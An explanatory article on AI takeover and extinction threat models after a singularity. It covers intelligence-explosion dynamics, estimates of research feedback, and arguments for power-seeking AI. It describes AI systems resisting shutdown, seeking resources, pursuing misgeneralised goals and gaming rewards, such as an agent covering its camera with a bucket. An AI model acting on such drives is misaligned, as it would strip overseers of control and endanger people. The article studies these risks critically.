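# Mass death and subjugation after a technological singularity: the threat models and what they assume

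## What a singularity is, and what counts as mass death or subjugation

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which humans can no longer predict or control technological progress, which is usually assumed to be driven by self-improving artificial intelligence (AI). Among writers who take the idea seriously, some expect much or all of humanity to die, some expect people to live on under a power they cannot remove, and others expect a world without disease or poverty.

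In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) repeats the anecdote in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but adds that von Neumann still seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not of a mind more capable than any human's. That idea came from the statistician I. J. Good.

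In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) described a machine that could design a better machine. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

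Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but many retellings leave it out. The argument for an explosion does not show that the machine would be docile. A machine could be good at designing machines and still be unwilling to take orders, and much of the later literature on AI risk is about that possibility. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent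 machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Vinge gave the idea its modern name and a darker tone. His Singularity is the moment technology creates intelligence greater than human, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed several ways this could happen: a computer or a large network wakes up, people are closely linked to computers, or biology is used to improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also acknowledged that he could be wrong. If engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance would level off early in the twenty-first century, and people would enjoy a golden age without runaway growth in intelligence.

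He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility but suggested that it might not be the scariest, asking readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. He also passed on a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Drexler said that, given all it could do, governments might decide they no longer need citizens. In that case, humans could bring about a similar outcome without any machine rebelling.

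The comparison with how people treat animals is weak evidence. People keep some animals as pets, farm others, ignore most and have wiped out many, so the comparison shows that a large gap in power is compatible with almost any treatment and gives no reason to expect one over another.

### Faster technology and the intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) found that people used the word "singularity" in very different senses. The loosest is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strictest, speed and intelligence both rise to infinity within a finite time, which he did not expect physics to allow. He settled on a sense in between, Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a feedback loop and capability grows faster and faster.

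The difference between an intelligence explosion and ordinary technological progress matters for the risk of mass death because an intelligence explosion would create a new holder of power, or give enormous power to whoever owned the machines. Cheaper gene sequencing and better batteries can upset many lives without creating anything that could compete with humanity for control of the planet. Vinge thought that progress without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

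Chalmers laid the argument out in steps so that critics could see which one to deny. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that, superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A looser definition is now common: AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Each step holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a nuclear war that destroys the means to continue or a decision to stop. He also had to assume that intelligence is a single thing on which different systems can be compared.

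This argument's conclusion is that there will be superintelligence. It contains no claim about what a superintelligence would want or how it would treat people, so someone could accept every step and still expect the outcome to be extremely good for people.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular advocate of the singularity, expects something close to that. The key idea of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, is that the pace of technological change is increasing, a tendency he calls the law of accelerating returns and regards as a continuation of biological evolution. The singularity arrives when progress becomes too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow, and the book sets the date at 2045. Kurzweil does not expect people to stay unenhanced. TIME's 2024 profile, *Ray Kurzweil*, describes the singularity as the moment when humans merge with AI through brain-computer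 links. "It won't be us versus AI," he said in remarks published in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*.

So a singularity does not by definition imply a catastrophe. But by Kurzweil's definition, people who cannot or will not merge will no longer be able to follow what is going on, and neither the acceleration nor the date determines how those who merge would treat them. Chalmers saw four possibilities for humans in a world with superhuman AI: they could go extinct, live in isolation from the machines, share a world with them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He preferred the last, as Kurzweil does, and worried that life as an inferior would lose much of its significance even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else.

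### The outcomes

"Catastrophe" covers too many different futures to be of much use in an argument. Five outcomes need separate names.

- Extinction is the death of every human being. Automated mines and power stations might still be running, but nobody is left alive, including the staff of the Antarctic research stations and the crews of submarines that were at sea when the dying began.
- Mass death is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within about five years, which at today's population means more than 800 million people. In a version with survivors, electricity and long-distance food transport fail across several continents, hunger and disease kill a billion people, and districts that can feed themselves carry on.
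- Subjugation is a loss of influence over the collective future that an AI, or a group of people who command one, keeps up by force or threat. A ruling family might own an automated police force that needs no human recruits. Its subjects eat and work, and anyone who organises a strike goes to prison.
- Comfortable disempowerment is the same loss of influence without the force and without the poverty. People have excellent medicine and long holidays and their parliaments still meet, but AI systems settle every question of consequence and no vote can overrule them.
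- A good outcome leaves people alive, better off and able to change course. New drugs have ended most diseases, and when voters dislike the way an AI system runs the hospitals, they replace it.

The one-tenth threshold is a convention, and another would work as well if everyone used it. The outcomes overlap. Extinction within five years is the extreme case of mass death, but a population that dwindled to nothing over two centuries would go extinct without mass death. Survivors of mass death could be subjugated. Subjugation and comfortable disempowerment can be temporary or can become lock-in, an arrangement of power so stable that those under it have no realistic way to change it.

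Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent losses: human extinction, a collapse of civilization from which survivors can never rebuild, and the loss of meaningful human influence. They argue that evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, because each requires a different explanation.

Extinction needs the most explanation. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a disaster that wrecked global institutions and killed billions would not kill everyone else without some further mechanism. The hard part of arguing for irreversible collapse is showing why the survivors could never reorganise, since a failure to recover by a particular date shows only that recovery is slow. Permanent disempowerment may involve no disaster, and Sienicki and Sienicki allow that humans could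 remain numerous and prosperous throughout. People already routinely delegate decisions and take them back when they wish, so we would need to explain how they would lose every practical means of revising the arrangement.

Their work is conceptual. It offers no estimate of how likely any of these outcomes is, and it cannot show that any of the pathways would reach its final stage. It is useful for spotting a common error in this subject, where an author establishes that AI could do serious damage and then writes as though this meant everyone would die.

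The same distinctions also make it hard to rank the outcomes by how bad they are. A catastrophe could kill an extraordinary number of people and leave the rest with a good chance of rebuilding, while a healthy population of billions could have lost its future for good. Whether lasting subjugation would be worse than extinction, as Vinge's remark about the scariest possibility suggests, depends on how the subjects would live and on what one values, so facts about AI cannot settle the question.

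### The chain of questions

A threat model is a causal account of how a harm would come about, including the conditions that must hold at each step. Many threat models for a singularity start from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such an AI need not be malicious or conscious. Chalmers gave the example of a powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he thought humans could not be expected to survive alongside it in the long run. Other threat models start from misuse, in which the AI does exactly what somebody asks and the request is harmful. Misalignment and misuse call for different remedies, since making an AI more obedient reduces the danger of misalignment but may well increase the danger of misuse.

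From either starting point, a story that ends in mass death without recovery has to answer yes to each of the following questions.

- F: does AI improve fast enough, and far enough, to give somebody or something an overwhelming advantage?
- S: does an AI system, or do the people who own it, seek power over everyone else?
- T: does the attempt succeed?
- D: does mass death follow?
- N: do the survivors fail to recover, or are there none?

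The chance of the whole story is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the line:

P(F, S, T, D, N) = P(F) × P(S | F) × P(T | F, S) × P(D | F, S, T) × P(N | F, S, T, D)

The upright bar means "given". It matters because the chance of one step can depend on another. If AI improves slowly, defenders have time to prepare and an attempt to seize power may well fail, but after very fast improvement the same attempt might meet little resistance. Anyone who estimates the chance of a successful takeover across all possible futures, then multiplies it by the chance of fast improvement, counts the slow futures twice.

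The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it cannot be higher than the smallest of them. A critic who is confident that one step is nearly impossible can therefore reject this particular story without disputing the other steps. Two people who arrive at similar final probabilities may also disagree about almost every step.

If the answers to F, S and T are all yes, the chain also forks. Either mass death follows, or most people go on living in a world that somebody else controls. An argument that an AI in power would keep people alive is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance of mass death and to raise the estimated chance of life under that AI by the same amount, but not to lower the estimated chance of losing control. If most people survive, the last question becomes whether they could ever win back their influence, that is, whether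 the arrangement is a lock-in.

Some routes skip steps altogether. Two states that fight a war over AI could kill hundreds of millions of people although neither of them wins, and a society that hands over its decisions bit by bit may never face an attempt to seize power. Sienicki and Sienicki make room for such cases by splitting the total in two. Let E be any of their permanent endpoints, C a catastrophe on the scale of civilization that AI helps to bring about, and Q the chance of avoiding every endpoint once that catastrophe has happened. Then

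P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The final term covers gradual disempowerment, among other things, and leaving it out amounts to assuming that its probability is zero. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. It helps readers avoid mistaking a worse Q for a higher total risk. Safeguards that mainly prevent smaller, recoverable disasters could lower the total risk while making Q worse, because the disasters that still happened would tend to be the terrible ones.

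Sienicki and Sienicki also say that AI improving AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for a permanent catastrophe. They think it could increase the danger by shortening the time available to respond, but could also improve defences. A sudden takeover by a single AI system depends far more on rapid improvement than a slow handover of decisions does.

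## How fast AI would have to improve

The pace of improvement matters to the catastrophe because people need calendar time to notice a fault in an AI system, find its cause and correct it, and rivals need it to catch up. Suppose a company takes three months to trace a fault in its best system. If the software doubles in quality every year, it will be about 19% better by then. If it doubles every month, it will be eight times better, and the diagnosis may apply to a system that nobody runs any more. Similarly, a developer six months behind the leader trails by a factor of 1.4 if quality doubles yearly and 64 if it doubles monthly.

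"Quality" here means how much useful work the software does with a given amount of computing, so software that is 64 times more efficient is not necessarily 64 times more powerful. Still, the example shows how an ordinary lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

A sudden takeover by a single AI system, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, depends most on speed, because slow progress would leave that system facing others of similar strength. A company that wanted to seize power with AI would also need a large lead, but a government that already commands an army might manage with a small one. Many AI systems acting together after years of ordinary use could take over even if AI improved at a moderate pace. A gradual loss of human influence requires no acceleration in AI progress. War may require only that governments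 expect such an acceleration. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warn in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

### The feedback loop

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out a quantity that decides whether it works. Let A be the quality of AI software and I the total amount of research that has gone into it, and suppose that

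A = I^r

The exponent r is the number of times quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that the stock of computer chips is fixed, so the pace of research is proportional to the quality of the software. In suitable units,

dI/dt = A = I^r

Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easier improvements come first. But the software doing the research is also twice as good, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. When r is above 1, that ratio is below 1 and the doublings get shorter and shorter. When r is 1, they all take the same time, which is steady exponential growth. When r is below 1, they get longer.

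With r = 1.5, for instance, each doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research as the last and takes about 0.79 times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much and takes about 1.35 times as long. The results below assume that the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
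| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.794 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 12/(1 − 0.794) months, and the formula gives infinite quality after about 58 months.

Real progress would not follow the curve that far. Any useful calculation takes some computing, so software has a maximum efficiency, and r must fall as developers approach it. The formula also assumes that each improvement takes effect as soon as it is found, but developers first have to train and test a new model. A value of r above 1 therefore implies a period of acceleration, but does not determine how long it lasts or how far it goes.

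A dangerous burst is still possible with r below 1, because the size of the initial jump can matter as much as r. Automation might add so many researchers at once that the first doubling took one month instead of twelve. With r = 0.7, the ten doublings would then take about four and a half years, almost exactly as long as with r = 1.5 and a twelve-month first doubling.

### Estimates of r

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has done much of the work on this model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treated r as the deciding quantity and concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was a serious possibility. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, tried to estimate its size. They assumed that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with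 a median of 1.2, and that full automation would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They also assumed a limit on how good software can get.

Their simulations gave a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Both figures assume that AI has become able to do all AI research, so neither is a forecast that an explosion will happen. The range for r is also wide, from 0.4, which in the simple model makes each doubling take 2.8 times as long as the last, to 3.6, which makes it take 0.6 times as long.

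The range is hard to narrow because nobody measures research inputs or results well. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the available data very imperfect.

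While growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes research effort to have roughly tripled each year. In one estimate it cites, the efficiency of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) also triples each year, which gives r = 1. In another, efficiency across the whole process grows tenfold each year, which gives r = 2.1. A third estimate has pretraining efficiency growing only 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, which gives r of about 0.4 and 0.8. Whether the loop would fizzle out or explode therefore depends on which estimate is right.

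One commenter on Davidson and Houlden's post worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence about the future. The concern seems fair. The simulation is useful for working out what a given r and initial jump would imply, but its 60% figure depends on guesses about the inputs.

### Harder ideas, slow experiments and scarce chips

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim with far too little evidence behind it, and that several ordinary features of research count against it. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Even if most parts of a process get faster, the parts that don't still limit its overall speed. Chips and energy run into physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

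His best-known example of ideas getting harder to find comes from the economists Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is good evidence against assuming that progress continues without more research effort, but it does not show that r is below 1. Over four decades, density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times, so each doubling of researchers came with nearly five doublings of density. In the model, that is an r of nearly 5. Because r already includes the rising difficulty of ideas, a sceptic has to show that software ideas get harder faster than better software makes up for it, and the estimates of r do not settle whether they do.

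Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved in roughly equal steps. If AI research is like this, software that is twice as efficient may be only slightly better at thinking up the next improvement. The usual reply is that a company can run twice as many copies of the software on the same chips, so each copy does not have to think better. Another reply is that equal steps on a chess rating correspond to equal multiples of the odds of winning, so whether the gains look small depends partly on how they are measured. Neither reply establishes that a million copies would make progress a thousand times faster than a thousand copies would.

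The need to run experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research, because experiments take chips and time. If a fifth of a project's time goes on experiments that better AI cannot shorten, the project would finish only five times sooner even if everything else became instantaneous. Experiments also take up much of the computing now. By one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used only about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments.

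Eth and Davidson, among others who take the software loop seriously, reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and that better researchers choose experiments better. This reply holds only if the results of small experiments carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer the question with data on AI companies' spending. When they counted total computing for experiments, extra researchers seemed able to substitute for it. But under the assumption that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, researchers and computing had to grow together, and the explosion stalled without more chips.

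The estimates of r have a related problem, because developers made their past software gains while training compute was growing fast. Some of the methods they found help mainly in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing available for training. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and then have no further effect until T grows. Under this formula, past software progress could be rapid and still be a poor guide to what software could do on a fixed stock of chips.

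Scarce chips would limit a software explosion, but AI could also help to make chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a loop in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that also includes producing the chips. They argue that the two broader loops could still take off if software stalled, gradually at first and then very fast. They think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack one would spread it over many countries and industries. So a slower start may be less favourable to a single system or ruler, but very advanced AI could still come later.

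### What the measurements show so far

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR's March 2026 correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

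The time horizon has grown quickly, but the tests have too few hard tasks to measure the latest models well. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Completing a task half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. The measurements also don't show why the horizon grew. According to a figure used by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity was more than tripling each year, so a shorter doubling time could reflect more chips and money as well as AI improving AI.

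Anthropic has tried to measure the loop more directly with an index of how much of its research AI carries out. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures warrant caution. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

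Those two results are compatible. If the shares of tasks matched shares of working time and the tasks were done one after another, eliminating 26% of the time would make the whole process only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people still lead, so the real effect could be larger, but the share of tasks that AI leads can rise rapidly to a high level before speed rises comparably. The gain would become very large only as the human share approached zero, which is one reason an acceleration could come with little warning.

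Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself, with no growth in human researchers or computing. They do not assume that AI does all the research. In their calculation, the loop sustains itself if

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research output from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. The 6.5 is the number of points the index rises when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. With r = 1, u has to exceed 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

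To see how close that is, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI added almost nothing to productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same calculation would be only 2 to 4% per point. Both surveys ask people to judge their own productivity, and a person who writes code four times as fast does not necessarily make discoveries four times as fast. On this evidence, the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the past year and a half.

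The calculation could be too reassuring for two reasons. First, it depends on r. If r is above about 1.8, which is well inside Forethought's range, even 9% per point is enough. Second, it averages over a period in which the effect was growing. If productivity had gone from twofold to fourfold during the last four points alone, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Nobody knows whether it did, but Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite two figures from companies describing their own products. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold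 in six months.

Politics could slow AI progress. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and such delays would also slow the loop if software progress needs ever larger training runs. High-quality data may run short too. Some improvements can happen only once. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum speed can get no more than twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI might produce "growth spurts", in which it rapidly improves the parts of AI development it is good at but is then held up by the rest.

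Chan and colleagues published the most prominent recent warning on 28 September 2026. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. They argue that only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome both diminishing returns and the delays caused by tasks that are hard to automate.

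That claim is about what could happen once automation is nearly complete, so it does not contradict the finding that the loop is still weak. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. The signatures are some evidence, because Pachocki and Clark can see how their own companies use AI. But they do not provide the missing estimate of r, and millions of copies would still have to share chips for their experiments. Among other measures, Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which would give people more time to find faults and reduce the advantage of a small lead.

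How much an acceleration would help an AI take control also depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think that a rapid rise in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a rise in all abilities at once. These narrow abilities are ones where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as programming, mathematics and making AI software more efficient. An AI might become superhuman at these and remain mediocre at running a factory or judging how a foreign government will react. Such an AI would still be dangerous wherever code alone can do the damage. But a takeover that depends on factories, soldiers or political allies would require gains in much messier kinds of work, and the feedback loop in AI research could speed up for some time without producing them.

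## Why an AI might seek power over people

Even a very capable AI would need a reason to try to take control. Most accounts of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against human wishes, give that reason in four steps.

1. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour. They do not write a goal into the system.
2. A system can therefore learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but differs from the one its developers had in mind.
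3. A system that plans well will find resources, continued operation and freedom from interference useful for almost any goal.
4. People can switch the system off, retrain it or take its resources away, so they are in its way.

A "goal" here means only an outcome that a system's plans reliably steer towards. A chess program has a goal in this sense, and it can beat its opponent without hating or being conscious of them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the argument is conditional. More resources may help a system with its task, depending on the task and the limits people have set, but this does not mean that every capable AI will seek power or resist people.

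### How a system could learn the wrong goal

A language model starts as billions of numbers set at random. A training program has the model produce text, scores the result and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. Early in training, the score measures how well the model predicts human writing. Later it measures how helpful the answers are, or whether the model completed a task. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but the program adjusts the numbers automatically. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every training example, they would receive the same score.

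Sometimes the reward itself doesn't measure what the designers wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives several examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red block was when it let go, so it stood the red block on end and let it fall.

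A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well as the chests. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests. This is known as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so someone could know every detail of the training process and still not know what the system will want. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.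 Similarly, a model rewarded for pleasing users might end up wanting something that merely accompanied pleased users in training. With enough power, it might find a way to get more of that without any users. They conclude that nobody can give a superintelligence a chosen goal with present methods, and that almost none of the goals it might have instead would be best achieved by keeping people alive and free.

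The first half of that conclusion has much better support than the second. The tomato and chest examples show that training does not fix a system's goal exactly, but not how bad the error will be. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires a system that either cares far too little about people losing control or wants something else enough to outweigh that loss.

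The comparison with evolution also omits an important difference, that developers can look at the results, change the training and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can correct only the faults they notice. A system that could tell it was in training would have reason to behave well whatever its goal was, and the test that matters comes when it is already too powerful to correct. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats good behaviour in training as proof of good goals, but it does not show that the goals are bad.

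Thorstad also thinks simple game-playing agents are a poor guide to language models, which have learned from text on almost every area of human knowledge, including morality. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task, since an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

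### Why different goals call for the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to copy itself and acquire more computers. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless something counteracted them.

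In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. He listed five: surviving, keeping its present goals, thinking better, improving its technology and gaining resources. An agent has reason to keep its present goals because it would stop working towards them if people changed them. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we should not expect a system to become kind just because it becomes more intelligent.

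The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turned the whole planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. The machine's goal has nothing to do with people, but they use matter and electricity that it could use for the proof, and they might stop it.

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, rejects this line of thought. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive and sometimes to dominate because evolution built those urges into them. In their view, AI systems did not evolve, so they can be intelligent without such urges unless somebody deliberately builds them in. In a public exchange with LeCun the same year, Russell said that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on even without a survival instinct, because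 it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied that designers would have to be incompetent to build such a robot with no way to add further limits once it misbehaved.

LeCun is right that an AI has no survival instinct by default, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require one. LeCun's second point is stronger. The coffee robot is no threat if designers can reliably make it care about staying within limits, which depends on how well training controls what a system learns.

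### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to settle whether fear of power-seeking AI merely projects human psychology onto machines. They studied a simple mathematical world in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a goal assigns a value to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that gets the most value possible.

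Suppose a robot must first choose whether to switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it can then settle permanently in either a library or a workshop.

```
start ─┬─ switch off ───> off
       └─ stay on ──────┬─> library
                        └─> workshop
```

Suppose an AI cares only about which of three end states it reaches, and its goal assigns them the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six such goals.

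| Off | Library | Workshop | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is the better choice under four of the six goals, although it is not an end in itself under any of them. If there were n places to go after staying on, the share of goals under which staying on is better would be n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for a thousand places.

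The proof works by pairing goals. Take any goal that favours switching off, and swap the values of "off" and "library". The new goal favours staying on. Every vote for switching off therefore has a matching vote for staying on, and the workshop supplies extra votes that nothing on the other side can match. The general result covers much more complicated worlds. Let F(a) be the set of futures open to the agent after action a, and F(b) the set after action b. If F(a) contains a copy of F(b) once some states have swapped labels, then, under certain conditions about which states the agent can reach, every goal satisfies

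(rearrangements of its values that favour a) ≥ (rearrangements that favour b)

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best value an agent could get from there, averaged over many goals and excluding the value of the state it already occupies. If each state's value is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that has been switched off has a power of 1/2, and one that can still choose between two places to settle has a power of 2/3. Staying alive counts as seeking power by this definition. In Pac-Man, for example, the best strategy under most ways of assigning value to the game's states is to avoid dying immediately, even though most of those assignments are nothing like the game's real scoring.

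An incentive to stay switched on can come from the structure of an AI's situation, without any human psychology. This answers the objection that people who expect AI to seek power are projecting human motives onto machines, but it does not show that the AI systems that companies train will seek power.

One reason is that the theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that a similar tendency holds for many ways of making decisions, such as picking at random among all plans that are good enough. The result requires that changing the goal an agent is given can redirect it from one outcome to another.

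The argument still lacks a link between the reward a system is trained on and the goal it learns. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), limits the prediction to trained systems that optimise their training reward, which the agent that collected keys did not do. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that reward shapes a system's habits of thought, and that it is wrong to assume the system will end up pursuing reward itself.

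Counting goals also doesn't show how likely each one is. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, and if more crimes were added to the list, even more rearrangements would favour crime. But it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a random shuffle. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that rewards without bad incentives are hard to find.

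Thorstad's other example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in different ways. By the same counting, most goals would now favour going to Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to avoid. A defender of the theorem could say that a sensible agent would treat all those states as more or less the same and stay away. That is surely right, but it means we need to know what the agent cares about before we can predict what it will do, and counting states was supposed to make that unnecessary.

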